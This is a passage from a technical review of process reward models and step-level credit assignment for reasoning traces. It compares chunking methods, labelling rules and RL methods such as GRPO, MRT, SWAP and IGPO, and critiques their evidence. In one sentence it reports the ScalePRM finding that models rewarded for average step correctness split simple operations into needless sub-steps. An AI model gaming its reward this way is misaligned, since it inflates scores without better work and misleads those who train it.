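Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, use a graph to calculate a single number. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to convert each trace into a diagram, with one node per reasoning step. The prompt told it to link two steps only if the later one uses information from the earlier one, and to colour failed attempts differently from successful steps. A new attempt branches from the point where the failed one began, not from its dead end. The score is

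Failed-step fraction = (number of failed nodes) / (number of all nodes)

A step counts as failed only if it belongs to an abandoned attempt, so a trace can end in a wrong answer and still have a fraction of zero. The fraction also depends on how much of the trace each node covers. A diagram of the invented trace might have eight nodes: the question, each of the three counts, the failed result 46, the correction, the second method and the answer. The fraction would then be 1/8, or 1/6 if the three counts shared one node.

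The researchers collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average from both the failed-step fraction and the correctness before calculating the correlation. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models in both subjects. Because of the subtraction, question difficulty can't explain this result, though it could explain the one in ThinkARM's study of correct answers. Shorter traces and traces with less checking also tended to be correct more often, but less consistently.

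Feng and colleagues emphasise that the correlations are consistent and statistically significant. But with a few thousand traces, a correlation of about 0.04 can be significant, so significance alone doesn't make the fraction a good predictor for a single trace. They also checked Claude's diagrams against human judgment less thoroughly than they checked their other labels. They report 90% agreement between people and the labelling model on passages labelled as review, but give no comparable figure for failed steps.

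### Removing a failed branch

As with thought switches, a correlation between traces of the same question still doesn't show which factor is the cause. Feng and colleagues therefore edited 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace just after a failed branch and sampled eight continuations. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

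| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that an abandoned attempt can harm later reasoning, because the problem and the text before the branch stay the same. An error with no link to the answer may therefore still matter. The summaries preserved most of the gain in three of the four comparisons, so telling a model about a failed attempt often does little harm. For the first failed branch of gpt-oss-120b, however, the summary raised the success rate by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.4 for deletion.

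The experiment in effect compares the value V just before a failed branch with V just after it, so the branches had an average advantage of −8 to −14 points. But every trace in the sample ended in a wrong answer, so V must have fallen to zero somewhere along the way, and a stretch of ordinary calculation from these traces could also have a negative advantage. Deleting successful stretches of the same length would show how much of the harm is specific to failed branches. Repeating the edit on traces that ended correctly would show whether some failed attempts help the model by ruling out an approach.

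The failed-step fraction also treats all abandoned branches alike, even though leaving a dead end is good reasoning. *ARBOR* (2026) checks whether a solution was still reachable from the point where the model left a branch, so leaving a dead end doesn't count as underthinking. This check is hard to do reliably for open-ended problems.

### Choosing among several answers

All three groups that predicted correctness also used their predictions to choose among several attempts at a problem. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and took the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this was about 5 to 13 points more accurate than a random choice. They regard the gain as causal evidence, but selection doesn't change the traces, and a score that merely correlates with correctness would also pick better answers.

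Banfi and colleagues tested methods for choosing among five responses to each MMLU-Pro question. The response chosen with CoT2Graph was correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average response and 50.8% for the one chosen with an outcome reward model. Combining CoT2Graph with a measure of the model's uncertainty raised its accuracy to 56.1%. The best method without a graph was 2.9 points behind CoT2Graph alone. If the test used only the 30% of the 600 questions that the researchers set aside, that gap is about five questions.

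Neither study compares its method with a majority vote, which needs no graph at all. Jiang and colleagues do, using ten responses to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest tokens | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Best tree score | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 71.2 |
| Majority vote weighted by tree score | 82.5 | 71.2 |

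For the DeepSeek model, choosing the response with the best tree was much less accurate than plain voting, and for QwQ it was slightly less accurate. Weighting the votes by tree score raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by two percentage points over plain voting and did not change QwQ's. The DeepSeek model's percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 problems, so the gain would be two problems.

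Voting is harder to use when answers can't easily be matched, as with computer programs. On programming problems, choosing among the DeepSeek model's responses by the best tree score gave a correct response 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for choosing the one with the fewest tokens. The paper gives two figures for a process reward model, 55.4% in the main text and 62.9% in an appendix. The lower figure is probably right, because the higher one is identical to a mathematics result in the same table and doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems in a test set that fits the other results.

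## Training reward models on larger chunks

Training a process reward model on long traces requires deciding how much text counts as one step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) includes this choice in its formal definition of a process reward model, which takes a text and returns a list of pieces, each with its own reward. An outcome reward model is the special case with only one piece.

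On this definition, dividing the traces differently produces a different reward model, even if the network and the training data stay the same. To find out whether larger units help, researchers have to train the same network on traces divided in two different ways while changing nothing else, and few have done so.

### Which scores survive a merge

Suppose the text s continues with step a and then step b. The sum of their advantages is

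A(s, a) + A(s followed by a, b) = [V(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s, a, b) − V(s, a)] = V(s, a, b) − V(s)

Adding the advantages of consecutive steps a and b cancels the value between them and gives the advantage of the two steps as a single unit. For example, if the value falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at a mistake and rises to 0.8 at its correction, the two steps score −0.3 and +0.6 separately and +0.3 as one chunk.

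A model can't raise this total by splitting its work into more steps, as it can with some other scores. For example, *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models rewarded partly for the average correctness of their steps broke simple operations into needless sub-steps. However, the merged score hides the mistake.

The correctness labels of individual steps can't simply be combined when the steps are merged into a larger chunk. A chunk that contains both a mistake and its correction has no clear label, because marking it wrong penalises the correction and marking it right rewards the mistake.

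One way to avoid mixed chunks is to grade small steps first, then merge neighbouring steps only if they have the same verdict. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does this for solutions that end correctly. This doesn't reduce the amount of grading, and a single wrong verdict can split a long correct passage into three units.

*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) merges steps by position instead, using a fixed-size window, and must then relabel every merged step. In its seven-step example, the fourth step is wrong and both of its neighbours are right, so any two-step window that includes the fourth contains one right step and one wrong step.

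*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a third solution, which is to label everything written so far rather than the latest step, much as Uesato and colleagues did. These labels are easy to merge because a chunk takes the label of the text up to its end, but they can never give credit for a correction.

### Labelling past the first error

*Beyond the First Error*, an early attempt to build a process reward model for traces that contain corrections, first tested three existing reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was correct in the first set, while solutions in the second contained mistakes that were later corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. MathShepherd's model accepted 79% and 27%. Solutions with corrections are probably longer too, which may explain part of the difference.

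The researchers rejected dividing traces at blank lines because this breaks up connected ideas and produces too many steps to label. Instead, they had language models divide about 2,000 published traces again, into steps that each hold one distinct piece of reasoning, with limits on the number and length of the steps. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces so that it would divide its own traces as it wrote them.

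These steps are large, at roughly 400 to 500 tokens each. The traces averaged 13.1 steps on MATH500 and 25.8 on AIME 2024. By contrast, Belkhiter and colleagues, who cut at line breaks, counted an average of 469 steps per AIME trace.

A language model labelled each step as right or wrong, using two rules for what follows an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if it adds no mistake of its own.
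- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new and sound approach, is right.

In a published example of these rules, the model has to rank five runners by speed, and in step 5 it calculates one speed as 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 to 8 rely on this figure and count as wrong, although steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait" and in step 8 the model declares the calculations correct. In step 9 the model finds the mistake, so steps 9 to 11 count as right.

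Step 5 is labelled wrong even though it also contains a correct speed for another runner. The instructions have no specific rule for a step that contains an error and its correction, but read literally, they score any step with an error 0. Such steps are probably common when each step is 400 tokens or more.

To choose a judge, the researchers asked people to check the verdicts of three models. These reviewers accepted 96.3% of the verdicts from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. They saw each model's verdict and explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

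The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1.7 million labelled steps. The table compares it with other models at picking the best of 64 solutions (accuracy in percent) and at judging single steps.

| Reward model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | F1 on single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same researchers' model trained on PRM800K | 71.2 | 13.3 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6 | 16.7 | 0.768 |
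| MathShepherd-7B | 77.8 | 26.7 | 0.523 |
| *Beyond the First Error* | 81.6 | 26.7 | 0.828 |

The gain on MATH500 is 3.8 points, and on AIME the new model ties with MathShepherd's at eight problems out of 30. Judging from the published precision and recall figures, about 61% of the test steps are correct, so a model that labeled every step correct would get an F1 score of about 0.76. The first two models in the table score barely higher.

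### Better labels or better units?

The new model differs from the models it was compared with in its training data, labels and units, so we can't tell from these results whether larger steps helped. The researchers ran two experiments to isolate the effect of the labels. In the first, they took about a million steps from the same solutions, cut in the same places, and labelled each step using eight rollouts. A reward model trained on these labels reached 76.0% when choosing among 64 solutions on MATH500, compared with 78.6% for one trained on the judge's labels.

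The rollouts took about 23,000 GPU hours. They also gave less stable labels, since two models used to generate the rollouts agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreed less on solutions with more steps. Some disagreement is expected, because a step's value depends on the model that generates the rollouts.

The second experiment tested whether labels after the first error are useful. One reward model learned from all the steps, another from the same solutions cut off at the first error, and a third from the cut-off solutions plus extra ones to equalise the number of labels. The table gives the accuracy on MATH500 when each model chose among different numbers of solutions.

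| Solutions to choose from | All steps | Cut off at first error | Cut off, with extra solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 32 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 64 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Labelling every step makes better use of a fixed set of solutions. With equal numbers of labels, though, the advantage disappears on MATH500. On AIME 2024, the model trained on all steps still solves more problems than the third model, but only one or two more.

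These models give each solution the score of its last step, which may hide some of the benefit of larger chunks. Using only the last score avoids multiplying hundreds of probabilities, but it also means that the scores of earlier steps, where the mistakes and corrections occur, don't directly affect which solution is chosen.

*Beyond the First Error* compares two ways of dividing traces, but only after training the reward model. The researchers divided another model's traces either at blank lines or at reflection words, merging short segments in the second case. Their reward model picked a correct answer to 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with the first method and 53.3% with the second, a difference of one problem. This is some evidence that the trained model works with different units. But the researchers didn't train a second reward model on blank-line steps, so we can't tell whether recutting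 the training traces improved the model.

More recent work has also focused on labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still uses rollouts to label steps, but it uses a language model to find rollouts that succeed only because a later step explicitly corrects the one being scored. It doesn't count these as successes, so a wrong step no longer looks right just because the model often recovers from it.

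A step's value properly includes the chance of recovering from a mistake. This filter removes the recoveries, so the score is closer to a judgment of whether the step is correct, and the scores of neighbouring steps can no longer be expected to add up as advantages do.

### Teaching a model to mark its own chunks

*StepWiser* combines larger chunks with labels from rollouts. Under its rules, a chunk should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation, and its lines should follow from one another without interruption. A new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as when the model moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. A formal check of an earlier result should therefore get its own chunk, but a mistake that the model fixes in the next line could easily stay with its correction.

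The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained models to apply these rules as follows:

1. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems, and they kept up to four correct ones per problem.
2. Llama-3.1-70B divided each solution eight times. They discarded any version that didn't reproduce the original text exactly.
3. They fine-tuned the small model on the divided solutions, so that it would mark its chunks as it wrote.

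The number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed, going from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and staying at 73.3% for the larger. But the models had learned only from correct solutions, so they had few examples of where to divide a solution around a serious mistake.

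To label the chunks, the researchers sampled 16 rollouts after each one and tried three rules. The simplest rule marks a chunk as good if at least one rollout succeeds. This is very lenient, because even if a mistake lowers the value to 0.2, at least one of 16 rollouts will succeed 97% of the time.

The second rule divides the value after the chunk by the value before it and marks the chunk as good if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 for the smaller model. The third rule combines the current value with a measure of progress, defined as the change in the chance that at least one of four rollouts succeeds.

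Turning a change in value into a yes-or-no label makes the result depend again on where the trace is divided. Suppose two consecutive steps each reduce the value to 85% of what it was. Both pass the threshold of 0.8. If they are merged into one chunk, that chunk reduces the value to 72% and fails.

Small steps are also more vulnerable to noise. If the true value is 0.5 before and after a step, estimates from 16 rollouts each will still give a ratio of 0.8 or less about 28% of the time. When a trace is cut into many small steps, many of them change almost nothing, and a large share of those will be labeled bad by chance.

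The researchers then trained a judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. The researchers prompt it to decide whether the chunk contains explicit errors, but the labels depend on rollouts, so the judge learns to predict how the model will continue. Du and colleagues found that untrained judges are poor at predicting this from the text.

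They tested the judge on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step in a solution. The score combines accuracy on solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. With the third labelling rule, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9, compared with 39.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. Both used the same chunks, so the gain came from the reinforcement learning and the written analysis. With the ratio labels, removing the analysis lowered the score from 60.5 to 47.9.

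The judge also helped models solve problems. After each chunk, it either accepted the text or made the model try again, up to five times. The smaller model's average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 31.2% to 36.9%. On MATH500, the model generated about 1,480 tokens per problem with the judge, including rejected chunks, and 616 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts.

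### A direct test of the cut

An appendix to *StepWiser* makes a comparison missing elsewhere, between judges trained on blank-line steps and judges trained on self-marked chunks. All the judges are of the smaller size, and the comparison covers two of the labelling rules and two training methods. The table gives the average ProcessBench scores.

| Label | Training | Blank-line steps | Self-marked chunks |
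|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Fine-tuned classifier | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Ratio of values | Fine-tuned classifier | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| At least one success | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio of values | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Larger chunks raised the scores of the judges trained with reinforcement learning by 3.7 and 5.2 points but made no difference to the classifiers' scores. These judges improved on all four parts of the benchmark under both labelling rules. Larger chunks also reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million, which saves about 32 million rollouts at 16 rollouts per step.

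The researchers suggest that chunking removes noisy and uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise than fine-tuning. Labels for small steps are noisy, which fits this explanation, but that noise doesn't explain why the classifiers gained nothing, since they learned from the same labels.

Another possible explanation is that the judge trained on chunks does better because its training units resemble those in the test. The work that introduced ProcessBench inspired the recutting method in *Beyond the First Error*, so the benchmark's steps are probably closer in size to chunks than to blank-line steps. Scoring both judges on a version of the benchmark split at blank lines would show how much this matters.

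The two reward models were probably also trained on solutions written by slightly different models, because a model has to be fine-tuned before it can mark chunks. This may have affected the comparison. Dividing one fixed set of solutions both ways would remove this difference. Repeated training runs would also help, because the results for individual parts of the benchmark vary a lot. For example, among the classifiers trained with the simplest labels, chunks raised the score on grade-school problems by 5.6 points and lowered it on MATH problems by 5.0 points.

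The largest gap in the evidence is that these solutions are only about 700 tokens long. The researchers report that most open reasoning models produce traces with more than 150 steps when cut at blank lines, each only about 30 tokens long. They expect chunking to help even more on these traces, but didn't have the resources to try it. Chunking longer traces would save more rollouts, but they also contain more mistakes that are corrected soon afterward, which a large chunk can hide.

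### Adding a score for the whole strategy

The reward model in *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines scores for individual steps with a score for the strategy of the whole trace. The researchers first tested how well existing reward models choose traces for training. They split 59,000 traces into steps at blank lines and scored the steps with each reward model. For each reward model, they then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 traces with the highest average step score. The table gives the accuracy of each fine-tuned model in percent.

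| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| MathShepherd's reward model | 13.3 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the traces | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring only the final responses | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human selection | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

MathShepherd's model did slightly worse than random choice. The much larger Qwen reward model did a little better when it scored only the final response and not the trace before it. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are suited to final responses and handle traces poorly because traces branch and have a looser structure. Splitting the traces at blank lines could also contribute to the poor results, and this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

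For each step of a trace, their own reward model learns to predict a blend of three scores:

- **Alignment** measures how similar the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response.
- **Quality** is GPT-4o's judgment of whether the step is sound.
- **Coherence** measures how closely the step is related to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

The alignment formula pairs each step of the trace with the step at the same position in the response, so it assumes that both have the same number of steps. This is unlikely when steps are split at blank lines, because a trace can have hundreds of steps and a response only a few. The coherence score favours steps that stay on the same topic, so it can penalise a model for rightly abandoning one approach for another.

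The strategy score avoids both difficulties. GPT-4o extracts a template of the general approach from the trace and its response. Another model then attempts the problem several times using this template, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. The template leaves out the details, so a mistake that the trace later corrects need not affect the score. The score also doesn't depend on where the trace is divided.

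Zou and colleagues rank traces by the average step score plus the strategy score times a weight. With a weight of 0.1, the model trained on the selected traces solved 8 of 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 1 of 15 from AIME 2025. With a weight of 0.8, it solved 12 and 5. MATH500 accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.6%.

This suggests that the score for the whole trace contributes much of the benefit. The experiment doesn't test the strategy score alone, so it can't show how much the step scores add. It also varies only the weight, not how the trace is divided into steps. The strong results in the table therefore support the combined method and its training data, but not any particular step size.

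### A sentence-level model for ordinary responses

The same choice is simpler for reward models that score ordinary chat responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on pairs of responses, one of which was preferred to the other. Nobody had to label individual sentences as right or wrong, so the problem of mixed labels didn't arise.

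Their model scores the text up to the end of each sentence. The reward of sentence i is a difference, much like an advantage:

reward of sentence i = score after sentence i − score after sentence i − 1

If every sentence has the same weight, the scores at the sentence boundaries cancel when these rewards are added, leaving only the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so its score doesn't affect which one wins. Training is therefore the same as for a model that scores only whole responses. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by letting the model learn a different weight for each sentence.

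Reward models that worked at the level of sentences, whole responses or tokens were trained on the same data with the same settings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, the sentence-level model was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for whole responses and 76.4% for tokens. Its lead was wider on reasoning questions, where it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for whole responses and 84.4% for tokens.

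This comparison tests units more fairly than most of the work on traces, but the sentence-level model also had learned weights. When the researchers replaced the weights with a plain average, its score fell to 78.0%, the same as for whole responses. Without the weights, dividing responses into sentences gave no gain on this test. A token-level model might also have improved with learned weights.

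Segmentation accuracy also affected the results. Qiu and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network to find sentence boundaries. When they replaced it with a less accurate one-layer version, the chat model trained with the resulting rewards won only 39% of comparisons against the original chat model. With a nine-layer version, the chat model won 50.1%, and training was about 20% slower.

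## Rewarding the reasoning model segment by segment

Step scores can also be used to train the reasoning model itself. This requires deciding how to divide the credit for a right answer among the parts of the trace that led to it.

### The same credit for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, is a common method for reinforcement learning on final answers. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* describes how GRPO calculates an advantage for each response by comparing its reward with those of the rest of its group, then applies that advantage to every token in the response.

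Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response in a group of four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others' is −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right response more likely. If that response is the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, training reinforces the false conclusion in sentence 6 as much as the correction in sentence 7.

False steps are more common in wrong responses than in right ones, so some of this misplaced credit cancels out, but only over many responses. When every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

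Segment-level methods give each unit its own advantage. With the invented values used earlier, the tokens in sentence 6 would get −0.20 and those in sentence 7 would get +0.35. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes assigning a segment's advantage either to all its tokens or only to those to which the model had assigned a low probability, on the grounds that these contribute most to the segment's advantage.

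The second option should make the exact position of a cut less important, since predictable words on the wrong side of the cut get no credit anyway. It doesn't help when a segment contains both an unexpected mistake and an unexpected correction, because both still get the same score.

### Progress from one thought to the next

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "episode" to mean a stretch of a trace uninterrupted by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". This is a thought rather than an episode in Schoenfeld's sense.

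They first tested whether additional thoughts help a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They cut its traces off after different numbers of thoughts and made it answer. Accuracy rose with each thought in traces with 6 to 10 thoughts, but in traces with 41 to 45 it didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Taking a majority vote over several answers from a shortened trace worked much better than letting the model continue, so the model often had useful information that it failed to use in further thoughts.

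Their training method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a right answer:

Progress of a thought = P(right answer if stopped after it) − P(right answer if stopped before it)

This is an advantage calculated from forced answers instead of full rollouts. It takes less compute, but forced answers undervalue plans, as in the trace about the base-16 number 66666. Using whole thoughts reduces this problem, because a thought often contains both a plan and the calculation that follows from it.

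In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes part of a trace, stops after a random number of thoughts, and produces several continuations from that point. In half of them it answers immediately, and in the other half it keeps reasoning. Qu and colleagues measure progress thought by thought, but they combine it with correctness into a single reward at the end of the trace instead of rewarding each thought's tokens separately. They say that using a single reward should be equivalent in theory but makes the training signal much noisier.

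The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

Qu and colleagues correctly report that MRT's gains were two to three times those of GRPO, but GRPO's gains were so small that MRT's lead is only about one point. They call the gains statistically significant, though repeating the training would show how much of the lead comes from chance differences between runs. MRT also used tokens 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficiently as GRPO. An explicit length penalty, by contrast, reduced DeepScaleR's accuracy to 50.8%.

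They also trained Llama models to alternate between solving a problem, finding an error and revising the solution. This format makes the boundaries explicit, and MRT again used fewer tokens than GRPO. But the two setups used different models and training data, so comparing them doesn't show whether explicit boundaries work better than marker words.

### Steps cut by token count

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* divides traces by length, not by units of reasoning. Its method, SWAP, counts off about 350 tokens and then extends the step to the next line break. The whole invented trace would fit into one step. SWAP allows at most 25 steps, so the steps become longer in traces of more than about 8,750 tokens. The paper calls the steps semantically coherent, but ending them at line breaks only prevents cuts in the middle of a line.

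After each step, SWAP measures the model's confidence in the correct answer. This confidence, ℓ, is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The reward for step k is

Δ(k) = max(0, ℓ(k) − the highest earlier value of ℓ)

Comparing each step with the highest earlier value prevents a model from earning credit by losing confidence and then regaining it. If ℓ rises from −3 to −1, falls to −2 and returns to −1, only the first rise earns a reward.

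SWAP also penalises responses that are longer than the median correct response in their group. The total penalty is

P = λ × (length − median length) / median length

where λ sets its strength. SWAP divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−g(k)/τ), where g(k) is the change in ℓ at step k and τ controls how unevenly the penalty is spread. Steps that add little confidence therefore bear most of the penalty.

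Suppose a correct response has 1,050 tokens in three steps, the median is 700 tokens, and λ and τ are both 1. The total penalty is 0.5. If the steps change ℓ by 1, 0 and 0, they receive about 16%, 42% and 42% of the penalty, which leaves them with rewards of +0.92, −0.21 and −0.21.

Each token then gets the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps. If we ignore a normalisation that SWAP applies first, the tokens in the three steps get +0.50, −0.42 and −0.21. SWAP adds these values to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.3, but only in correct responses. In wrong responses, all tokens still have the same advantage.

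The researchers trained two models that had learned from R1's outputs, using 40,000 mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, with 64% fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, with 51% fewer tokens. The researchers claim the smaller model improved on every benchmark, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 23.5% to 23.3%.

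Several variants of the smaller model help to show where the gains come from:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only, no separate reward for the answer | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Answer and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Same, with the length penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4 | 4,676 |
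| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

SWAP, which directs the penalty at steps that add little confidence, uses a quarter fewer tokens than a version that spreads the penalty evenly, with the same average accuracy. The saving may come partly from the penalty acting more strongly in SWAP. Increasing λ in the even version until both models write equally long responses would show whether directing the penalty helps.

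Under this method, a check that finds an error can raise the model's confidence in the correct answer and earn a reward, while one that confirms a right answer earns nothing and receives a large share of any length penalty. Whether a check will find an error can't be known before it is written, so the penalty may discourage both kinds. When the researchers raised the weight of the step rewards above about 0.4, accuracy on the AIME problems fell sharply, which suggests that training had started to remove reasoning the model needed.

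### Unlearning a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, estimate a step's importance by changing the model instead of the text. They cut traces at blank lines and apply the following procedure to each step:

1. The model reads the text before the step and immediately gives an answer.
2. The researchers train a temporary copy of the model to make the step less likely after that text. This is a form of unlearning, and it takes five small updates. A second training term keeps the copy's predictions on other traces close to the original's.
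3. They compare how confident the original and the copy are in the answer from stage 1.

The step's credit is the size of the difference:

Credit = |ℓ(original model) − ℓ(copy)|

Neither model sees the step itself. The method assumes that the model has already begun to compute its next step before writing it, and that its current answer may depend on this computation. The model writes nothing after the change, so it can't compensate by writing the missing idea again, as it can in resampling experiments.

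The credit doesn't show whether a step is helpful, because it uses the absolute size of the change and the answer in stage 1 can be wrong, especially early in a trace. A step that strengthens a mistaken belief can therefore get high credit.

Li and colleagues found that unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning low-credit ones. The two kinds of copy performed about equally well on 25 unrelated problems, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. But this test wouldn't detect damage limited to the mathematics in the original problem.

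Training a separate copy for every step would be too slow during reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces for each model in advance and labelled the top 40% as important. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict these labels from the text.

Their training method, IGPO, starts with an advantage for the whole response that favours short correct answers. It then adjusts this advantage for each step:

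- In a correct response with a positive advantage, unimportant steps get only 70% of it in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one.
- In a correct response with a negative advantage, usually because it is too long, important steps get no penalty.
- In a wrong response, nothing changes.

These adjustments never reverse the sign of an advantage, so a false step in a successful response can be reinforced less than the steps around it but never penalized. IGPO therefore mainly teaches the model what to leave out, and does less to separate mistakes from corrections.

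On six mathematics benchmarks, IGPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 54.5% to 62.9% and cut its token use by 57%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%, with 62% fewer tokens. Responses also became shorter on programming, science and general-knowledge tests, although the larger model's accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.3 points.

Most of the accuracy gain may not come from the step credit. IGPO's reward follows the method of Arora and Zanette, which gives every step in a response the same advantage. In the same comparison, that method reached 62.2% and 73.7%, 0.7 and 0.2 points below IGPO, while IGPO used 18% and 41% fewer tokens. As with SWAP, step-level credit seems to shorten the traces more than it improves the answers.

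Unlearning may not be essential either. When Li and colleagues used a simpler perturbation to label the steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy, but its responses were somewhat longer.

### Do the cuts have to make sense?

If steps cut by token count train a model as well as steps that follow the reasoning, training doesn't need units that a reader would recognise. Testing this requires changing how the steps are cut while keeping the rewards, average step length and training data the same, which none of these studies does.

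SWAP and IGPO started from the same two models and share five mathematics benchmarks. The table compares their average results on those benchmarks, and each change is relative to the starting accuracy in the same paper.

| Model | Method | Cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | SWAP | About 350 tokens | +5.7 | 64% |
| 1.5B | IGPO | Blank lines | +8.3 | 58% |
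| 7B | SWAP | About 350 tokens | +2.6 | 51% |
| 7B | IGPO | Blank lines | +4.3 | 62% |

IGPO has larger accuracy gains than SWAP, but it also trained for 1,200 updates, compared with 623 for SWAP, and used different rewards. Its steps, which are split at blank lines, are probably much smaller, and they often don't follow the structure of the reasoning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether cutting at meaningful points is better.

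The comparison in Li and colleagues' paper also makes SWAP look worse than it is. SWAP's researchers found that it raised the smaller model's accuracy on OlympiadBench by 10 points, from 35.1% to 45.1%. The paper compares that 45.1% with a starting accuracy of 48.6%, which suggests that SWAP made the model less accurate.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides the only direct test of how to cut a trace, comparing several step lengths for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH500 was 83.6% with 150-token steps and 86.5% with 350-token steps. With 650-token steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 33.9% to 29.0%, and the average response grew from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens. The researchers conclude that small steps distort the estimates of importance and large steps make them too coarse.

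Step size therefore seems to matter, but the best size may depend on the other settings. If the limit of 25 steps also applied to the smaller size, traces longer than 8,750 tokens would have been divided in the same way whether the step size was 150 or 350 tokens. The comparison would then mostly reflect shorter traces.

SWAP's results show that a step doesn't have to be a complete thought to be useful in training, but they don't show whether complete thoughts would work better. A good test would replace SWAP's steps with chunks of about 350 tokens chosen by a language model. This should be practical, since *Beyond the First Error* used chunks only slightly larger.

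### When step rewards help

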